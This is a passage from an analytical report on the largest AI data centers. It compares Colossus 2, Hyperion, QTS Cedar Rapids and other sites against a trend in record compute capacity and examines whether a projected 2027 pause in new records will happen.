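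All five seem to have been late. The power estimates are uncertain enough that one of the two sites at 0.8 gigawatts could already have passed the mark, but errors in these estimates are unlikely to explain every delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) also reports that gigawatt projects were running behind, which led the two developers to look for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

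The trend from the 2025 study was too low for the largest site, while the schedules for individual sites were too optimistic. Both can happen because a trend in record size can stay on course if one builder succeeds, even when most large projects are late.

### The pause expected in 2027

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that no data center would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected two sites to bring the record back to its trend. The figures behind that projection show how large the gap would be:

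| Date | Expected record holder | Capacity (H100e) | Trend line (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 0.88 million |
| October 2027 | Google's Goodnight site | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.5 million |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

Just before Goodnight's expansion, the record would be only 28 percent of the trend value. Even Hyperion would be 29 percent below the trend line, though still within the 90 percent prediction interval, the range expected to contain nine out of ten new records if the fitted trend holds. The return toward the trend would be brief, because Epoch AI listed nothing larger than Hyperion through early April 2028, when the line reaches about 7 million.

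The projected pause already looks less likely, because Colossus 2 has grown by a third since Epoch AI made the projection. In late November it had 1.475 million H100e, slightly above the 1.4 million on the trend line. Epoch AI was still right that no other site would overtake it. The site's planned 1,531 megawatts in 2027 would support about 1.8 million H100e at its present efficiency.

In their SemiAnalysis article *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) count 3.6 gigawatts under construction across SpaceX's sites and expect Colossus 2 to add nearly 2 gigawatts in just under a year. They estimate that construction takes about five months for one new building, MiniHard, and four for another site, Gun Range. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Gun Range and a second Mississippi site, Spam, are due by the end of the year.

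If 1 gigawatt of that expansion were running by July 2027, Colossus 2 would have roughly 2.4 to 2.7 million H100e, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. The trend line for that date is 2.9 million, so there would be hardly any pause. But finished buildings still need chips and electricity, and the fast construction times reported by SemiAnalysis don't show how soon either will arrive.

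The evidence on electricity is mixed. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reported that Elon Musk said a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility, would add almost 1 gigawatt. The utility had not confirmed the amount, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on 1 December that the site was connected. Some of that power could replace power from on-site gas turbines, so the connection doesn't prove that the site has a gigawatt of new chips.

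The sites expected to end the pause are less certain. Epoch AI's June projection gave QTS Cedar Rapids 990,000 H100e by 15 November 2026, but the site is not among the five largest on the late-November list, and the fifth-largest has only 769,000. Either construction is behind schedule or Epoch AI has lowered its estimate. Prometheus was due to reach 1.0 million by October but had 770,000 in late November. Abilene reached its projected 1 million around the expected date.

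In November, Epoch AI still expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. To reach that on its planned 1,632 megawatts, it would need nearly twice as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2 has today, so the forecast depends on a new generation of chips as well as on construction.

Construction is continuing across the industry. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses in advanced construction for delivery in 2027. But that averages about 600 megawatts per campus, half the current IT power of Colossus 2, so the count is better evidence of total capacity than of the next record.

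Known plans for 2028 are closer to the 2025 study's power forecast than to the recent trend in record IT power. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest planned, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power by the second quarter, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total. The study's trend gives 2.9 gigawatts for June 2028 once the missing three months are included. If the record for IT power keeps doubling every ten months from its November level, it will exceed 4 gigawatts by then.

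A list of known projects is likely to miss some sites that will matter in 2028. Epoch AI found that builders took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt, so a company could still begin a record-breaking site in 2027 and open it in 2028.
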